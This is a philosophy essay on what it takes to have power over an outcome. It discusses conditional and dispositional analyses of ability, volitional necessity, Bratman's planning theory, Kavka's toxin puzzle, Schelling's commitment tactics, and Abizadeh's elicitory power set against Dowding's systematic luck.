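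Other philosophers, the "new dispositionalists", treat an ability as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. On this view, a person is able to do something if she is disposed to do it when she tries. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that this approach has some of the same problems as the conditional analysis. The encyclopedia's entry treats the search for a better account as unfinished. It accepts that Lehrer's example refutes the simple analysis, but adds that a critic must still explain why the analysis is so nearly right.

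One could also keep the analysis but limit it to non-psychological ability, meaning what an agent can do if we set aside obstacles in the agent's own mind. The sister would then have the non-psychological ability to vote no but lack the psychological ability. That describes her accurately, but we still have to decide which kind of ability power requires.

### Definitions that begin with what the agent wants

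Definitions of power often have the same form as the conditional analysis. Some, like Goldman's, refer to what the agent wants, and others, like Lovett's, refer to what she tries to do. The two kinds can have different implications for someone who wants an outcome but cannot try for it.

The sister wants the merger stopped, but it goes ahead, so she lacks the power to block it if power is getting an outcome when one wants it. If power is instead getting an outcome when one tries for it, she has that power, because the merger would have failed if she had tried to say no.

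Suppose that she worships her brother so completely that nothing could make her want to oppose him. If she did want to, she would say no without hesitation, and the merger would fail. By both definitions, this more devoted sister has the power to block it. By the first definition, the brother could therefore give his sister power over the merger by deepening her devotion until she could no longer want to oppose him. That is absurd, since he would control her vote more firmly than before.

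Abizadeh's welcome test has the same weakness. It gives the right answer about Mill's legal authority over his wife, but Mill could presumably have come to favour using that authority, whereas the devoted sister could not come to favour opposing her brother.

The obvious repair is to require that the agent be able to want the outcome, but then we have to explain "able" again. We cannot explain it by saying that she would want the outcome if she wanted to want it, because she may also be unable to want to want it.

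### The man who cannot stop dumping rubbish

There is also a serious case that the frightened sister kept her power. Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, considers whether justice can require people to do what they cannot bring themselves to do. His example is Bill, who dumps his household rubbish by the side of the road because that is easier than wrapping it and leaving it at the kerb. Bill is deeply selfish, but he has no phobia or illness. He wishes he had more willpower, yet he cannot bring himself to stop.

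Estlund grants that people have a duty to do something only if they can do it. If being unable to will an act made a person unable to do it, Bill, who cannot bring himself to stop dumping his rubbish, would have no duty to stop. Estlund thinks this would be silly, and concludes that Bill can stop. Bill's excuse would fail even if every other human being shared it, and it would fail for them too.

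Estlund defines a person as able to do something if she would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. Drawing the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack on the first attempt is possible, but nobody is able to do it by this definition, because anyone who tried would probably fail.

Estlund (2020), in *Precis of Utopophobia*, adds a case in which nothing is wrong with the agent's will. He could easily dance like a chicken during a lecture, but he never will. Being certain that people won't do something therefore doesn't show that they can't. A minister who says she cannot raise taxes may, like the lecturer, be able to do it even though she never will. If so, her critics would be right to say that she has the power.

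Someone could accept that Bill has a duty and still deny that he can stop. On that view, his selfishness makes him unable to stop but doesn't excuse him, because it is what we blame him for. The political philosopher David Wiens has challenged the claim that people like Bill keep their ability, and Estlund (2015) defends it in *Reply to Wiens*.

Estlund's view does have an advantage when we apply it to power. If a minister's signature would release money for famine relief, but she is too selfish to sign, she should not be able to say that she had no power to help.

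But Estlund sets aside addictions, phobias and compulsions, and allows that some of them may cancel a duty. His definition of ability has no such exception. The man with the aversion would succeed in taking a red sweet if he tried and did not give up, so by this definition he can take one. The definition is a version of the conditional analysis, so Lehrer's example counts against it too. To use Estlund's argument without accepting that the man can take a red sweet, we need a way to distinguish the man from Bill.

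### Seeing a reason and acting on it

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 book *Responsibility and Control* distinguishes *receptivity*, the capacity to recognise reasons for acting, from *reactivity*, the capacity to turn those reasons into choices and then into action. The frightened sister is receptive to the reasons for voting no but does not react to them, so her will fails although her thought is intact. The totalitarian leader to whom it could never occur to open the camps is not even receptive to the reasons for opening them.

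It also suggests a test: change the person's reasons and see whether their behaviour changes. If Bill would take his rubbish home to avoid a £50 fine, it was misleading of him to say that he couldn't. Similarly, the lecturer would presumably dance like a chicken to save a child's life. Estlund notes that threats and incentives can often overcome what looks like an incapacity, and credits Thomas Nagel with the idea that some alleged incapacities may simply be unwillingness.

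Addiction is harder to classify, partly because an addict may be able to do one thing but not another that sounds similar. A heavy smoker who waits until he has left the petrol station to light a cigarette shows that he can refrain for ten minutes, but not that he can refrain for a year. If he is a prime minister with the power to ban smoking in his own office, he may be able to issue the ban this morning but not keep to it.

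Fischer and Ravizza required very little reactivity for moral responsibility. There need only be some possible situation in which the agent's usual way of deciding would lead him to act on a good reason for doing otherwise. They thought that if this way of deciding could react to one such reason, it could react to any.

The philosopher Alfred Mele objected with the case of an agoraphobic man who has not left his house for years. He will not go next door for his daughter's wedding, though he longs to, but he would run outside if the house caught fire. This does not seem to show that he can attend the wedding, because the fire would not only give him another reason to go out but also make staying in more frightening than leaving.

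To decide whether an agent has a power, it seems better to ask whether she would respond to the kind of reasons she would have for using it. The sister's reason for voting no would be to save her money. If she would vote no to save a large enough sum, she has some power to protect her money, though less than someone who would do so to save a small one. If she would oppose her brother only to save somebody's life, she has the power to save a life with her vote but not to save her money.

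Estlund's glass bridge example illustrates how the question of power differs from the question of blame. Suppose someone could save several lives only by crossing a glass bridge 4,000 feet above a river, and fear stops her. Estlund thinks she still has a duty to cross, but that her fear may excuse her. It would not excuse her if she could bring herself to cross for a cat but not for a human being, because that would show she cared too little about people. Crossing for the cat would also be evidence that she was able to cross. We might still doubt that she could do it for a person, much as we doubt that the agoraphobic could leave for the wedding, but we would blame her anyway.

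### People who cannot because they care

Some people are unable to do something because they care so much about something else. Harry Frankfurt called this *volitional necessity*, and his best-known example is Martin Luther's declaration that he could do no other. Frankfurt also imagined a mother who decides to give up her child for adoption but finds that she cannot go through with it. Unlike an unwilling addict, who wants to be rid of his craving, she does not want to be rid of the love that stops her.

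Suppose a president could not bring herself to destroy an enemy city, because she cares too much about the people who live there. No bribe or threat would change her mind. Her missiles work and her officers would obey her, so most of us would say that she has the power to destroy the city but will never use it.

The test of changing the reasons shows how she differs from the man with the aversion. Her refusal depends on what she thinks the order would do, so she would give it if she learned that everyone had left the city and that destroying it would stop an epidemic. The man would still be unable to touch a red sweet, whatever he learned about them.

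Even so, an enemy who knew the president well would not fear an attack on a crowded city until her successor took office. So in one sense she has the power to destroy an empty city but not a crowded one. The devoted sister could resemble either the president or the man with the aversion. If her devotion would end when she learned that her brother was cheating her, she has power that she does not use. But if nothing she could learn would end it, her brother has the power over her vote.

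In another case, which Frankfurt published in 1969, the obstacle comes from someone else. Suppose the brother has secretly put a device in his sister's brain that will make her choose yes if she is about to choose no. She wrongly believes that the merger will make her rich, and she votes yes without any help from the device.

Frankfurt held that such a person is responsible for what she does although she could not have done otherwise. The new dispositionalists answer that she keeps a general ability to choose differently, which the device is only set to block. But this general ability does little to show that she had power over the merger, since her partner could not have persuaded her to block it however good his arguments were. She is responsible for supporting the merger but did not have the power to stop it, so Morriss was wrong if he meant that showing a lack of power always removes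 responsibility.

### What settles a power that can go either way

In Book Theta of the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle discussed the will's part in using a power. He observed that medicine concerns both health and disease, because a doctor who understands how to restore health also understands how to destroy it. If medical knowledge worked as automatically as fire does, the doctor would heal and harm a patient at the same time, which is impossible. Aristotle concluded in chapter 5 that something else, "desire or choice", must determine which the doctor does, and that he will do whichever he desires decisively.

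The sister wanted to vote no, but her desire was not decisive. This description correctly locates the failure in her desire, but it doesn't settle whether she could have desired a no vote more decisively.

Philosophers now disagree about what makes such a power "two-way". Steward (2020), in *Agency as a Two-Way Power*, responds to a dilemma from Kim Frost. If a single description, such as "acting", covers everything a two-way power does, the power seems to be an ordinary one-way power. If no single description does, it seems to be two one-way powers, such as a power to cry and a power to refrain from crying. Frost's solution is to return to Aristotle's doctor, whose single body of knowledge explains how he can both heal and harm.

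Steward answers that the two ways are using the power and not using it, rather than two different uses of it. Someone who can sing uses that power only when she sings, but the power is two-way because she may sing or stay silent even when all the conditions for singing are in place. Steward also thinks many animals have two-way powers, so these powers cannot depend on the kind of understanding a doctor has.

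On this account, when someone acts voluntarily, her doing so is what makes it right to say that she wanted to. Desire is not a further condition that must be present before she acts. Steward admits that Aristotle probably did not hold this view. The account also fits the case of the frightened sister badly. If she voted yes voluntarily, she must have wanted to do that more than she wanted to vote no. If she could not have done anything else, her vote was not the use of a two-way power. We cannot tell from the account which of these is true.

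*Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* (2026) rejects both interpretations of the text. In the passage from chapter 5, Aristotle is discussing the powers of people with knowledge, and he elsewhere restricts choice to adult human beings. But the doctor's knowledge enables him to understand both health and disease, and he heals or harms someone only when desire is added as a further, partial cause.

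If this is right, a surgeon who cannot bring himself to operate on his own daughter has lost none of his medical power in Aristotle's sense. He still knows how to remove her appendix, but he lacks the desire he would need to act on that knowledge, so he cannot remove it today. Power over an outcome therefore seems to require both the knowledge and the desire.

Holding power should not require as much as Steward requires of agency, though. Steward holds that an agent must be able either to act or not to act, given exactly the same past. If determinism is true, nobody can do this, and Steward accepts that there would then be no agents. Even then, tenants would need to know which landlord could raise their rent. Estlund assumes that ordinary talk of what people can do would still hold if determinism were true, and theories of power have good reason to assume the same.

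Even philosophers who accept two-way powers disagree about whether those powers are basic. Van Miltenburg and Ometto (2018), in *Free Will and Mental Powers*, observe that an open window can prevent a radiator from heating a room, but this doesn't mean that whether the room gets heated is up to the radiator. They argue that the power to act is two-way because it is a power to reason about what to do. Buckareff, in *Two-Way Powers as Derivative Powers*, agrees that people see themselves as having two-way powers when they make decisions, but argues that these powers derive from more basic ones. Both views allow that the frightened sister could understand her reasons perfectly and still be unable to act on them.

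### Power over oneself

Gilabert holds that self-discipline is power over oneself. If so, the sister needs power over herself to have power over the merger, because she would stop it by getting herself to say no. If she lacks that self-discipline, her 2 per cent of the shares does not give her power over the merger.

Power over oneself also affects power between people. Gilabert remarks that a group may accept someone as its leader because she has more self-discipline than they do, and that people can lose command of themselves after someone has dominated them for a long time. Suppose the brother has shouted his sister down at every family dinner for thirty years. Even if he says nothing at the meeting, her fear adds her 2 per cent to his 49 and gives him a majority. Her weakness of will is therefore partly a result of his power over her, and it would be unfair to call it only a fault in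 her character.

The distinction between general and specific ability helps to identify which abilities someone with a phobia has and lacks. The man with the aversion has a general ability to pick up small sweets, but he lacks the specific ability to pick up a red one from the bowl in front of him. The tennis player without a racquet also lacks a specific ability, but she would gain it if someone handed her a racquet. The man's aversion would stop him in any setting, so while it lasts he seems to lack even the general ability to pick up red sweets.

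A new dispositionalist might disagree, because something can keep a disposition that an obstacle prevents it from showing. A crystal glass full of packing material is still fragile, though it would not break if struck. Perhaps the aversion hides the man's ability in the same way. Randolph Clarke replied that if something would prevent me from acting, and I have no say in whether it is there or what it does, then it is not up to me whether I use my capacity. That seems decisive for power over an outcome, since a hidden capacity would not help the man if his life depended on swallowing a red pill.

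The sister's inability is much narrower than his. She votes against the partner whenever she disagrees with him, and she could vote against her brother if he were not in the room. She has a general ability to vote as she thinks best, but she loses the specific ability when she sits opposite her brother. The evening before the meeting, when she was alone, she could still have signed a form letting somebody else cast her vote.

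## Must the agent be able to commit itself in advance?

Suppose the sister signs the form the evening before the meeting, and the partner uses her vote to block the merger. The sister has stopped the merger by making sure she wouldn't cast the vote herself. Signing the form is one way for an agent to commit itself in advance. A more ordinary way is to make a decision and stick to it.

### Making up one's mind

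A mayor has enough money to build a tram line or a hospital, but not both. She wants them about equally and has the authority to order either, but she hasn't decided between them. When she decides on the tram, her wants and her authority may stay the same, but she stops asking which of the two to build and starts asking where the line should run.

Some philosophers have tried to explain an intention as a combination of a desire and a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, most philosophers of action now think this cannot be done. In the best-known alternative, Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of plans that people make in outline and fill in later.

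In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman gives two reasons for forming intentions in advance instead of deciding at the time. We often have too little time to deliberate when we need to act, and we have to coordinate our actions with other people's and with our own later actions. Once the mayor intends to build the tram, she has a definite problem to work on, and she can dismiss any option that conflicts with her plan, such as selling the land for the depot. She will normally act on the intention when the time comes, and until then she will not reopen the question without a reason.

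Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report, which we have no general reason to follow if our view of the situation turns out to be wrong. Bratman thinks this comparison leaves out the drawbacks of reconsidering. Suppose you are on your way into a theatre when you learn that a string quartet is playing nearby. You might choose the quartet if you stopped to compare the two, but that takes time and could upset your other arrangements. So it can be reasonable to act on an intention that you would reasonably have dropped if you had thought again. This resistance to reconsideration makes an intention a commitment. You should still think again if you learn that you cannot do what you intended, or if it is obvious that changing your plan would be worth the trouble.

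Now suppose that the mayor cannot commit herself in this way. Every Monday she weighs the tram against the hospital afresh, and some small piece of news tips the balance. She digs up a road in March, stops in April to buy land for the hospital, and sells the land in June. Her judgement is sound each week and her officials carry out every order, but the city never gets a tram line. Contractors also won't hire staff for a ten-year project on her word. Similarly, Bratman points out that I will go further out of my way to meet you for lunch if I know that you rarely drop such plans.

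A mayor who wanted the tram far more than anything else could finish it without being able to commit herself in advance, because she would reach the same decision when she reconsidered it every Monday. But she would waste a lot of time reconsidering, and she would fail at any long project that she valued about as much as an alternative. So in general, an agent that cannot commit itself lacks power over outcomes that need coordinated steps over time, even if it has power over each step.

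*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) disputes Bratman's claims that forming an intention ends deliberation and turns our attention from ends to means. It draws on reinforcement learning, a theory of how agents learn by comparing the outcomes of their choices with what they expected. Perhaps people do keep deliberating about their ends, but the mayor can still think about the hospital as long as doing so does not keep stopping work on the tram.

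### A million dollars for an intention

The mayor must do much more than intend to build her tram line to get it. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes an outcome that depends on an intention alone. A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you have that intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, and you are then free to change your mind.

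You can't win the money by planning to form the intention tonight and drop it after breakfast, because with that plan you do not intend to drink the toxin, and the scanner will show that you don't. You might resolve to go through with it, since a million dollars is worth a day's illness. But you know that by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. Hiring someone to kill you if you failed to drink would give you an excellent reason to do it, but the contract forbids that kind of arrangement, as well as hypnosis.

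Kavka concludes that you cannot form the intention to drink, or can do so only with extreme difficulty, although drinking is an act "well within your power". You are not volitionally unable to drink, because you would gladly do it if the billionaire paid you for drinking. But we base our intentions on reasons for acting, much as we base our beliefs on evidence, and the money gives you a strong reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink. So you apparently lack power over whether you get the money, even though you have power over whether you drink.

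In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) replies that a rational person can form the intention, and will then drink the toxin. He thinks we should judge a way of deliberating by everything that follows from having it, including the opportunities it gives us. Someone who considers only the future consequences of each act will refuse the toxin tomorrow, so she cannot intend tonight to drink it, and she doesn't get the million dollars. Someone who keeps a commitment whenever making and keeping it leaves her better off than making none will get the million and be ill for a day. She would do better by taking the money and not drinking, but she cannot choose that in advance.

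Gauthier adds that if the billionaire allowed it, you would be wise to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a time lock set to release the toxin into your mouth. Making up your mind to drink it would get you the same money without the uncomfortable night. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, similarly suggests that paying to penalise or remove one's alternatives may be needlessly roundabout when one could just be resolute. Edward McClennen also defended "resolute choice" in the toxin case.

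Bratman disagrees. When the afternoon comes, you will clearly see that not drinking is better from then on. Drinking because you have a generally useful habit of keeping to your plans would be like keeping a rule when you can see that breaking it would do more good. And if you know tonight that you will see this tomorrow, you cannot intend to drink.

Gauthier's argument shows that it would pay to be the sort of person who drinks the toxin, but not that we can become that sort of person by midnight. For the question of power, whether drinking is rational matters less than whether a particular agent would do it. Kavka allows that a person who took pride in never releasing herself from a promise to herself might win the money, in which case she has a power that most of us lack.

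Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, explains the difficulty without assuming that we intend only what we have good reason to do, since people often intend to do foolish things. He argues that you cannot intend to do something if you believe that, when the time comes, you will have no motive that could explain your doing it intentionally. He tests this against Alfred Mele's case of Ted, who is cursed to drink every vial of toxin he meets and can decide only whether he drinks it intentionally. Ted's intentions last until he has a reason to revoke them, and he will have no reason to revoke this one, because he is going to drink the toxin anyway. He can therefore form the intention and collect the million, while the rest of us can't because we are free not to drink.

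### The power to bind oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling thought that people in conflict often gain from losing an option, as Ted does. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argues that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer says he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller doesn't believe him. So he makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. He can show the seller the bet, and she must then take $16,000 or lose the sale.

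The same reasoning applies to threats. Suppose one company (the incumbent) has the only supermarket in a town, and another (the entrant) is deciding whether to open a second. If the entrant opens one, the incumbent can accommodate it by sharing the market or fight it with a price war.

| What happens | Entrant's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The entrant stays out | 0 | 10 |
| The entrant comes in and the incumbent accommodates it | 4 | 4 |
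| The entrant comes in and the incumbent fights | −2 | −2 |

The incumbent would like to keep the entrant out by threatening a price war. But once the entrant has come in, the incumbent would get −2 from fighting and 4 from accommodating, so it would accommodate. The entrant can work this out, so it ignores the threat. It expects 4 from coming in and 0 from staying out, so it comes in, and the incumbent gets 4.

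If the entrant believes that the incumbent is committed to fighting, it expects a payoff of −2 from entering, so it stays out. The incumbent then gets 10 without fighting. Schelling observes that the more certain it is that someone would carry out such a threat, the less likely she is to have to do so.

The incumbent could commit itself as the house buyer did, by signing a contract to pay a third party 7 if it ever accommodates an entrant. Accommodating would then leave it with −3, so it would rather fight and get −2. But the third party has to be hard to reach. If the entrant came in anyway, the third party would earn nothing from the price war, so it might accept a small payment from the entrant to cancel the contract.

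The entrant must also hear about the contract in time. If it has already signed a lease it cannot break, the two companies will fight and both will lose. Suppose the entrant will come in regardless with probability p. The incumbent then gets an average of 10(1 − p) − 2p, or 10 − 12p, if it commits, and 4 if it does not. The commitment is worth making only if p is less than one half.

If Gauthier is right, a rational incumbent cannot do without a contract by simply resolving to fight. He considers a quarrel between two farmers over the upkeep of a shared lane, in which the outcomes rank in the same order as in the table, and concludes that a rational agent cannot sincerely make a one-off threat of this kind. Someone who drinks the toxin is still better off than if they had never committed themselves, because they have the million. But an incumbent that carries out a failed threat gets −2,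 when it could have had 4 by never making the threat.

Gauthier thinks that a rational agent can adopt a *policy* of making and carrying out threats, as long as the policy leaves it better off overall. Suppose the incumbent has supermarkets in twenty towns. If its policy keeps entrants out of eighteen, it earns 176 even after fighting in the other two, compared with 80 for accommodating an entrant in every town. But it cannot sincerely make a threat if carrying it out once would lose more than the whole policy could gain.

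A successful bluff would also keep the entrant out, just as a robber can succeed with an unloaded gun. An incumbent that bluffs well therefore has some of the power of one that can commit itself. But Schelling points out that it is usually easier to convince people of something true than of something false, and the surest way for the incumbent to persuade the entrant that it would fight is to commit itself to fighting.

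### Gaining power by losing options

The incumbent gets the entrant to stay away by giving up its option to accommodate, which is awkward for anyone who identifies power with the number of options an agent has. *Harmful Options* bases that view on the intuition that a rational agent can always ignore an option it doesn't want, so having more options should make it more powerful. The incumbent can ignore its option to accommodate, but the entrant will take that option into account for as long as the incumbent has it.

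A defender of the view might answer that we should count the options before the incumbent signs the contract. At that point, an incumbent that can bind itself has every option that other incumbents have, plus the option to remove one by signing.

This answer works for people who bind themselves, but sometimes a person gains because someone else removes an option. *How often does taking away options help* gives an example from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A woman who favours one driver removes the steering wheel from his car beforehand. The other driver has to swerve, so her favourite wins, though he had fewer options from the start and never chose to give any up. Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, a study of constitutions, argues that a real commitment need not be self-imposed. If that is right, the driver was committed.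 But the woman decided who would win, so his victory is better evidence of her power than of his.

An agent that binds itself can use up its power by doing so, much as a person uses up her savings when she buys a house. Before signing, the incumbent controls whether the entrant comes in, because the entrant will stay out if the incumbent signs and come in if it doesn't. That meets both halves of Goldman's definition. Suppose the incumbent signs an irrevocable contract and later decides that it would welcome a neighbour, because two supermarkets would bring more shoppers into town. It can no longer get the entrant to come in, since the entrant still expects a price war.

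The incumbent was therefore powerful because it could choose whether to bind itself. This fits Parietti's view that power consists of open possibilities, as long as we look for the possibilities before the contract. But like the prisoner's forty colours of paint, the contract counts against measuring power by the number of options.

### Which powers need commitment

Most powers that an agent can use in a single act do not require it to commit itself in advance. A king who changes his mind every hour can still have a town burned tonight, and a clerk in a pensions office can delete a record on impulse. The agent's intention does have to last until the act is done, since a person whose intentions lasted only a second could not cross a room. But an agent can keep an intention that long without being able to settle today what it will do next year.

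Commitment can also give power to people without wealth or position. Geanakoplos and Chou, in *The Power of Commitment*, discuss figures such as Luther and Gandhi, who began with neither but changed whole societies. An opponent who knows that someone will never compromise has to give way or suffer the harm of a conflict.

Conversely, an agent with great resources may lack particular powers because it cannot commit itself. Suppose the changeable king besieges a city and offers to spare everyone if they open the gates. He means it, and his soldiers would obey an order to spare them. But the people inside know that he may change his mind by morning, so they keep the gates shut. He has the power to spare them, but he cannot use that promise to get them to surrender. He might succeed if he sent his daughter into the city as a hostage until his army had gone home.

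## Can an agent hold power without doing or deciding anything?

Some people get what they want without having to promise, threaten or order anything. Abizadeh describes a mafia godfather whose henchmen know his aims so well that they act on his wishes before he expresses them. A police officer is building a case against the godfather, who has never heard of the officer. The henchmen know the godfather would want the officer dead if he knew about the case, so they kill the officer without telling the godfather.

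The godfather did not notice the danger, judge how serious it was, see a way to deal with it or decide anything. If he still had power over whether the officer lived, then at least one kind of power requires no recognition, evaluation, appreciation or commitment.

### The godfather who says nothing

Abizadeh calls this kind of power *elicitory*, because the godfather elicits the outcome from other people rather than bringing it about by his own intentional actions. To have it, an agent therefore needs to pass only the welcome test, in both versions. The godfather passes because he welcomes the officer's death and his henchmen would try to achieve whatever else he came to want. He may even prefer this kind of power, since it saves him effort and lets him deny having ordered anything.

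But the henchmen did have all four capacities. They noticed the officer, judged the threat, saw their chance and decided to kill. So the example shows only that the person with the power need not be the one who has these capacities. It does not show that such an outcome can come about without anyone having them.

The henchmen also have to be right about what the godfather wants. Suppose the officer has secretly married the godfather's daughter, and the godfather would have spared him for her sake. An ordinary boss who heard of the plan to kill the officer could stop it, but this godfather never hears of it, so he has power over the officer's life only to the extent that his henchmen judge his wishes correctly.

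### Why the henchmen serve him

Perhaps the henchmen are afraid of the godfather. In one version of the story, he is vengeful and might kill them for incompetence or disloyalty if they let the officer live. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the "rule of anticipated reactions". A critic could say that such a godfather has ordinary power after all, because his henchmen are responding to what he does, has done or would do. Abizadeh considers three forms of this objection.

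The godfather may owe his reputation to people he killed years ago. If so, he used his power then to create the conditions that now let him get his way without acting. But a person can also have such a reputation without having earned it. A capitalist might own a giant corporation that he would move abroad if taxes rose, with disastrous effects on the country. He would intend only the profits, not the disaster. The government might keep taxes low because it knows how owners of such corporations behave, whatever this owner has done in the past.

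The godfather may also have a standing intention to punish anyone who fails him. Abizadeh concedes that the godfather would then be exercising power through action, like the farmer who stands ready with her rain machine. But a man can be disposed to take revenge without having considered what he would do if his men betrayed him.

Lastly, one could widen the idea of power through action to include what the godfather *would* do if betrayed. Abizadeh answers that the henchmen would serve him just as well if they merely believed he would take revenge. This reply is sound, but the other versions of the story support the point more directly, because nobody in them fears the godfather.

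The *figurehead* cannot punish his men, and they know it. They serve him because rival gangs would destroy them if he fell, and because doing what they think he wants stops them from working at cross-purposes. The *old* godfather has outlived his rivals and can't leave his bed. His henchmen have served him so long that they can't imagine another purpose in life. Abizadeh's most extreme case is a charismatic prophet whose admirers enjoy serving her so much that they fulfil her wishes before she is conscious of having them. They read those wishes from her looks, smell and manner.

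The prophet can hold power without being aware of her wishes, but she must have them. If her admirers had decided that prophets like figs, and brought her figs regardless of what she wanted to eat, she would have no power over what they served her.

Someone who thinks that all power works through action can reply that the prophet and the old godfather could get the same things by asking, so they have the ordinary power to give orders and are lucky not to have to use it. Testing this reply requires someone who cannot act. Suppose a stroke leaves the old godfather unable to speak or move, but his face still flushes when something displeases him. His henchmen read out names at his bedside and watch his face to decide who lives. He isn't trying to signal to them, and he couldn't stop himself from flushing if he tried. Yet who lives still depends on what the godfather wants, so a family that wants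 its son spared has reason to make the old man fond of him.

It is hard to deny that this man has power. Abizadeh makes the same practical point about elicitory power in general, that it is worth influencing what its holders want even though they don't have to do anything.

If he does have power, the only capacity that every holder of power must have is the ability to favour some outcomes over others. He would lose his power if he fell into a permanent coma. His henchmen might go on killing the people he would have wanted dead, but they would be following their memory of him, and he could no longer come to want anything different.

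### Power that comes from a position

Abizadeh calls elicitory power *structural* when a person has it because of her position in a social structure. A social structure here is a set of relationships that other people's expectations, rules and habits keep stable. A police chief's power to give orders also depends on her position, but it isn't structural in this strict sense because it works through her actions.

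Abizadeh imagines a society in which people pay close attention to how anyone with light skin would like them to behave, and behave that way. A man with darker skin, whose wishes they ignore, buys a cream that lightens his skin, and people start treating him as he wants. He has clearly exercised power over how they treat him. But he spent money and effort to get what light-skinned people have without doing anything, so it would be odd to say that he has this power and they don't.

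The people around a light-skinned man adjust to his wishes, so his advantage is more than luck. A critic might compare him to people born in a sunny town, who are just lucky with the weather, unlike someone who exercises power by moving there. But the sun shines there whether or not the residents want it to.

Structural power differs from merely benefiting in the same way. If a neighbour happens to splash water on your parched garden, you benefit, but you have elicited the water only if her behaviour depends on what you want, perhaps because she hopes to win your favour. Even a regular benefit may not involve power. Abizadeh gives the example of a water system that will need no maintenance in his lifetime. It always gives him the clean water he wants, but it would keep supplying water even if he came to prefer kombucha.

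Abizadeh also argues that an agent's wishes can ensure an outcome without causing it. Suppose the godfather and his son always want the same things, but the henchmen find the son easier to read. In an emergency, the henchmen act on the son's wishes and kill the officer. If the son had not wanted the officer dead, they would have worked out what the father wanted and killed the officer anyway. The father's wishes therefore ensured the death, even though the henchmen acted on the son's.

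The most doubtful case is a small businessman whose family responsibilities tie him to one place. Hundreds of other small businesses there would leave if taxes rose, so the government keeps taxes low. He gets the taxes he wants, although his wishes don't affect the government, and still wouldn't if the others changed their minds. Later, all the businesses, including his, come to need educated workers, so they prefer higher taxes that pay for schools. The government raises taxes to keep the others from leaving, and he again gets what he wants. Abizadeh concludes that he has structural power, because outcomes vary systematically with his preferences.

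Tax levels and the businessman's preferences do vary together, but only because his preferences change when everyone else's do. If he alone came to favour higher taxes, taxes would stay low. Similarly, a teenager whose taste in music always changes with her classmates' will keep hearing songs she likes on the radio, but she has no power over what it plays. Abizadeh's test gives a believable result for the businessman only if we ask what would happen if his whole class changed its mind, and that seems to measure the power of the class. It would be more natural to say that he is lucky to want what powerful people want.

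### Lucky or powerful?

Brian Barry thought that all "passive beneficiaries of the activities of others" are lucky rather than powerful. Steven Lukes and LaDawn Haglund illustrate his view in *Power and Luck*. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful.

Keith Dowding developed the idea. By his definition, which Lukes and Haglund quote, a person's power is how likely she would be to get what she wants if she acted, considered across all the worlds that differ from ours only in what everybody else wants. Her luck depends on what other people want, but her power is the same in all these worlds. In a later reply to critics, Dowding adds that we identify agents' power by their resources.

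Dowding calls people *systematically lucky* when the structure of their society gets them what they want without their having to act. In an interview with Boag for the magazine *New Philosopher*, he says he partly had British farmers in mind. After the Second World War they were only about 2 per cent of voters and were not concentrated in marginal constituencies, but governments of both parties often did what they wanted. One explanation was that farming mattered strategically, so the government wanted much the same things as the farmers.

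Abizadeh could agree with Dowding about the farmers. If they had instead wanted to turn their fields into golf courses, a government worried about the food supply would presumably have refused, so policy did not depend on their wishes. The two disagree only about people, such as the godfather, who would still get their way if they wanted something else.

Whether the godfather is lucky by Dowding's definition depends partly on what we imagine his henchmen wanting. If they no longer want to serve him, he gets nothing. But a minister would also get nothing if her officials no longer wanted to obey her, and Dowding counts authority and reputation among the resources that give people power. If the officials' readiness to obey is a resource of the minister's, the henchmen's devotion should be a resource of the godfather's. We should then keep their devotion fixed and imagine only that they would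 rather spare the officer. They would still kill the officer, because they do what they think the godfather wants. Only the words "if you act" in the definition would then stop us from calling the paralysed godfather powerful, and Dowding would need to show why those words matter so much.

In the interview he accepts that privilege reproduces itself, but says the difference matters because privilege that people act to preserve needs a different remedy from privilege that continues without anyone noticing. Dismissing a corrupt official, for example, would not remove a bias that everyone has absorbed since childhood. But we can keep this distinction by speaking of two kinds of power, as Abizadeh does, without calling one of them luck.

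Lukes and Haglund attack the idea of systematic luck more directly. Dowding held that capitalists in a capitalist democracy are systematically lucky because politicians who want re-election have reasons of their own to protect business. Lukes and Haglund reply that those reasons exist because elections depend so heavily on what capitalists do. Capitalists therefore limit what politicians can do just by carrying on their ordinary activities. Being born rich may be luck, but it is not luck that the rich continue to have such advantages, since Scandinavian countries have chosen to distribute income and power differently.

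Dowding also thought that many groups are powerless because they find it hard to organise, even when nobody is trying to stop them. Lukes and Haglund answer that powerful people may have made organising hard. American law, for example, gives workers little protection if their employer fires them for forming a union. They argue that attributing such results to luck doesn't explain them, since luck means chance or fate.

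Dowding rejects that last step in his interview with Boag. He thinks most people would say that someone who wins $1 million at odds of 1,000 to 1 is luckier than someone who wins $1,000 at odds of 10 million to 1, so luck cannot simply be chance. He is right that systematic luck need not be random, but calling someone lucky still means only that he got what he wanted without trying, and doesn't explain why he got it.

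The historical part of the reply has a different weakness. Suppose a woman lives on tax-free land because her grandfather bribed a minister. Parliament could end the exemption tomorrow, and nothing she wanted or did would make any difference. Her grandfather's power explains her advantage but gives her no power over the tax. The point about elections is stronger, because it concerns what politicians now do in response to capitalists.

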